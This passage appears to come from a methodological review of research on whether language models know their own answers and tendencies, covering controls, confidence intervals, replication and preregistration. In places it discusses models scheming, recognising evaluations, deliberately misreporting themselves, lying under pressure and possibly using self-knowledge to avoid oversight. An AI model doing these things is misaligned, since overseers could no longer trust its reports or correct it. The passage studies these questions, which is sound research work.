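| | Binder and colleagues | Blandfort and Pawar |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, after training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour | Twelve model entries from six labs, tested in mid-2026 without such training |
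| What the model reports | A property of one short answer it would give | How often it behaves a certain way in each of several situations |
| Kind of task | Short answers on datasets left out of the training | Nine public evaluations, covering behaviour such as giving in to pushback |
| Elicitation | A direct question, with no written reasoning | A direct question about "you", with the exact test items |
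| Metric | Share of predictions that are right | Correlation between predicted and measured rates |
| Comparison | The other model, trained on the first one's behaviour | The same question about AI agents in general |
| Result | 48.5% against 31.8% for Llama, 49.4% against 36.6% for GPT-4o | +0.24 against +0.28 |
| Uncertainty | The advantage varied by model and was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 | Difference of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03) |

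The two claims are compatible when written this way, because one is about single answers and the other is about general tendencies. Two studies contradict each other only if they match in every row above the result and their results differ by more than their uncertainty allows.

The uncertainty should also limit how strongly researchers word a claim. Before scoring their final data, Blandfort and Pawar decided which wording each confidence interval would permit. They chose 0.05 as the smallest difference in correlation that mattered:

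| Confidence interval for the advantage | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | The two methods are equivalent |
| Upper end below +0.05 | Any advantage is too small to matter |
| Includes zero, upper end at +0.05 or above | No advantage found, but one is still possible |
| Entirely above zero | A small or substantial advantage |

The interval for asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage is too small to matter. Comparing frontier models' self-reports with smaller models' gave a difference of +0.02, but the interval was wider, from −0.12 to +0.17, so the result supports only the conclusion that no advantage was found. Blandfort and Pawar say this in their results, but their introduction makes the stronger claim that scale "does not change this".

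### How to estimate the uncertainty

The usual standard error for a percentage is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of successes and n is the number of independent results. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions ten times each, and it judges itself correctly in 80% of the 1,000 replies. If all the replies are independent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. But if the model gives the same judgement every time it sees a question, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller (2024), in which standard errors that account for repeated questions were more than three times the usual ones.

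The formula also fails on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the central limit theorem, the basis of most error bars, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred results. For example, Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 control trials on Qwen3-235B without injecting a thought, and the model never reported one. The formula therefore gives a false-positive rate of 0% with no uncertainty. But a model with a true rate of 9.5% would have a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 30 trials. Qwen's lowest detection rate, 3.6%, might therefore be no higher than its false-positive rate.

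### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Claim it tests | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model as predictor | Anyone with the same information could make the prediction | A model predicts its own answers or behaviour better than an outsider | The outsider may be a weaker model or know less |
| Generic subject | The model is describing AI systems in general | A model accurately reports its own tendencies | It may imagine itself in both cases |
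| Input-only classifier | The text gives the answer away | A model or probe uses information from hidden states | A better classifier may find more clues |
| Items on which models disagree | Shared successes and failures hide a model's own information | A model has no special information about its answers | These items can mislead the outside predictor |
| Hand-checked grading | The grader's mistakes follow the confidence scores | Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | People make mistakes too, and may check too few answers |
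| Unrelated questions under the same intervention | The intervention makes the model say "yes" to anything | A model notices an injected concept | Answer counts can hide a push towards "yes" |

Most of these controls guard against false positives. Using items on which models disagree, as Ashuach and colleagues did, can also correct a false negative.

A study needs only the controls that bear on its claim. To show that hidden states contain information the text doesn't, researchers need to check whether a classifier could catch wrong answers from the question alone. A developer who just wants to catch wrong answers doesn't need that check.

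*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured this difference in a Qwen model and a Llama model. One task depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. Hidden states detected errors well on this task, but adding them to a detector that already used information from the model's output raised its AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. A detector given only the identifier in the question reached 0.983 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone detected errors less well, but adding them to the output-based detector raised its AUROC more, by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. All four gains were real, and the small gains on the identifier task don't show that the hidden states contained little information, because the baseline there was already nearly perfect.

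Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for any skill other than self-knowledge that a task requires, such as following a strict answer format. A model that can't use a 0–20 scale correctly may have information about its own accuracy that its scores don't show.

### Lessons from research on people and apes

The comparison with an outsider has a precedent in psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own choices. In one, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

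In another experiment, people memorised words that could influence their later answers, then guessed which ones had. Outsiders who had only heard about the experiment guessed too. The two groups' guesses agreed closely with each other, but not with the words' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using common theories about what influences people, not by observing the causes in themselves. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves much as they describe AI agents in general.

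This comparison has limits. Both groups in the word experiment were wrong, and a tie between two bad predictors means something different from a tie between two good ones, so researchers should report both scores as well as the difference. Nisbett and Wilson's negative conclusion was only about people's knowledge of the causes of their behaviour. They accepted that people know some other things about themselves better than observers do, such as what they are paying attention to and what they plan to do.

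*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a warning from attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. But researchers tended to record the impressive cases without counting how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. When Terrace analysed recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

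Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking controls, using vague theories and attributing beliefs and intentions to models without justification. In one of their examples, which concerns self-knowledge, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that recognising an evaluation in a transcript is different from knowing that you are being evaluated.

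A researcher who had worked on some of the criticised studies agreed that many needed better controls, but argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. Controls are essential for showing how often a model does something, because the right instructions can produce almost any behaviour. A single example can be enough to show that a model can do something too complicated to happen by chance, or to refute a claim that it never does something. The researcher also defended words such as "believes", because they make papers much easier to follow and can accurately describe the character a model plays, which is what users mostly deal with.

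A single well-controlled case of a model noticing an injected concept can refute the claim that models can't do this. Showing that models do it reliably requires a detection rate and a false-positive rate.

Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* draws the opposite lesson from animal research. For much of the 20th century, scientists' desire for rigour and fear of treating animals like people led them to deny complex thinking in animals. Later work found it in apes, crows, octopuses and honeybees. Researchers have made both kinds of mistake, so they need controls to avoid seeing abilities that aren't there and better elicitation to avoid missing real ones.

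### Why failures understate and successes can overstate

When a model fails a test of self-knowledge, it may lack the information, or the test may have failed to elicit it. The best controlled result so far is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had stopped at their plain question about injected concepts, their result would have been correct for that question but very misleading about what Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can do.

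A model might also have information that it is reluctant to report. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics. People in one group see a list of harmless habits, and each person says only how many they have. People in another group do the same with a list that has one sensitive habit added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people have the sensitive habit, although nobody has admitted to it.

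Blandfort and Pawar used this method with six smaller models on four of their evaluations. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' real behaviour (interval −0.09 to +0.10). Letting the models avoid admitting anything therefore didn't reveal hidden self-knowledge. This result makes reluctance a less likely explanation for the models' poor self-reports, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

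A success can also mislead, especially if the control is weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly from the first 48 tokens of its reply, before it had stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758. Simple features of the text gave 0.515, so the hidden states seemed to add 0.243. But a classifier using the words in the question and those 48 tokens reached 0.641, which reduced the advantage to 0.118, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.206. A better text classifier might reduce it further.

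*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found an even smaller advantage for hidden states, which predicted correctness at most three percentage points better than the best features of the prompt. That difference was within the noise. A score that doesn't control for clues in the text is therefore not even a lower bound on self-knowledge, because those clues might explain the whole score.

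### Three ways to replicate a study

Researchers can repeat a study exactly, re-analyse its data, or test the same claim by another method, and a failure to confirm the original finding means something different in each case.

An exact repetition runs the same procedure on the same version of the model. If the result changes, the original may have been a fluke, or the model or procedure may have changed without anyone recording it. The software used in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) checked the model's version name after every request and stopped if the name had changed. This precaution is useful, but it can't detect changes that a company makes without changing the name.

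Re-analysis starts from the saved replies, so differences between runs of the model can't affect it. If the conclusion changes, the cause is a mistake or a debatable choice in the analysis, as with the faulty grader in Cacioli's study. Re-analysis can't show whether new replies would support the conclusion, but researchers can still do it after a company withdraws the model. Blandfort and Pawar published their measurements and the models' predictions for this reason. They recommend using the saved data to check their numbers and using their code to repeat the study on new models.

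A claim has the strongest support when a different method confirms it, because two different methods are less likely to share a flaw. A failure to confirm it is harder to interpret, because the original result may be an artifact of its method, or the two methods may measure different abilities. For example, Llama-3.1-8B failed Hahami and colleagues' yes-or-no test for injected concepts but did well when asked to locate an injected concept, and neither result refutes the other.

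Running the same procedure on a different model is not an exact replication. The failures that Singh and colleagues found in open models are evidence against a general claim about language models, but they do not show whether Claude can do better.

An exact repetition can also succeed when the original conclusion was wrong. If a researcher tries many prompts and reports only the one that gave the desired result, that prompt will probably give the same result again. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publish their full plan in advance, including the prompts, settings, rules for invalid replies and types of model that qualify. Researchers would then test the first qualifying model released after the plan, so nobody can have tuned the prompt to it.

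Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. Across both tasks, when a setup produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in about 73% of cases. In a preregistered test, six of seven such setups produced no false finding on the next model, Grok 4.20. The safeguard is useful, but roughly a quarter of the false findings in the larger test would have survived it.

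Testing the next model is a good check on a claim about self-knowledge in language models in general. For a claim about one model, it would be better to preregister a test of that model on new questions, because it may know things about itself that the next model doesn't. This problem doesn't arise when the question is whether a review from 2020 is AI-written, since the answer is the same whichever model reads it.

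Preregistration also lets readers see where a study departed from its plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, lists its planned and actual analyses side by side. The plan excluded empty replies, but one analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty replies as harmful omissions. Under the planned rule, five of the six models, all but GPT-5.2, met the study's statistical threshold for harmful omissions. Researchers studying self-knowledge must likewise decide whether to exclude or score replies in which a model refuses to give its confidence.

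A negative result also needs a check afterwards that the change under test took place, as *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of transcription software, recommends. In a concept injection study, a software error could leave the hidden states unchanged, and the model would then be right to report nothing. The same paper notes that researchers still disagree about how well preregistration suits exploratory work. A reasonable compromise is to explore freely on some questions and models, then test the resulting claim on others with a fixed plan.

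### Matching the claim to the decision

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs confidence scores with good discrimination. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The system withholds the 300 answers with the lowest confidence, including 170 of the wrong ones. Of the remaining 700 answers, 30 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 4%. If confidence had been unrelated to correctness, the error rate would have stayed at about 20%.

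Confidence scores don't have to come from introspection, but researchers should have tested them on the kinds of question users ask, with reliable grading. The scores' calibration also matters if the system uses a fixed rule, such as answering only when confidence is above 90%. The same applies to deciding when to search the web. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* points out that unnecessary searches are slow and can add misleading material, while too few lead to made-up answers.

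A developer can rely on a model's description of its own tendencies only if the description is accurate about that specific model. Suppose that nine models lie under pressure in 5% of cases and a tenth model lies in 40%. A description of AI systems in general might put the rate at about 5% for all ten, which would be nearly right on average but would miss the only model that needed attention. The developer would need evidence that self-reports identify the unusual model, and do so better than a generic question or another model's prediction. Without that evidence, the developer should not be reassured when a model says it would not lie.

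Judging a model's risk may require estimating abilities it hasn't shown, such as knowing which test questions it could answer or noticing an intervention. Low scores on a direct question are weak evidence that the model lacks these abilities. Evaluators should also try other prompts, read token probabilities and hidden states, and test whether a small amount of training brings the ability out. Success after training would show that the model could learn the ability, which is relevant to risk even if the original model lacked it.

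Summerfield and colleagues object to accepting weaker evidence of dangerous behaviour on account of its potentially severe consequences, because they think this invites bias and could damage the field's credibility. But a developer can take precautions against a possibility without claiming that it is established, provided the researchers have stated their uncertainty. The interval for frontier models' self-reports ran from 0.12 below those of smaller models to 0.17 above. A developer should plan for the lower end when relying on those reports, and for the upper end when the worry is that a model could use self-knowledge to avoid oversight.
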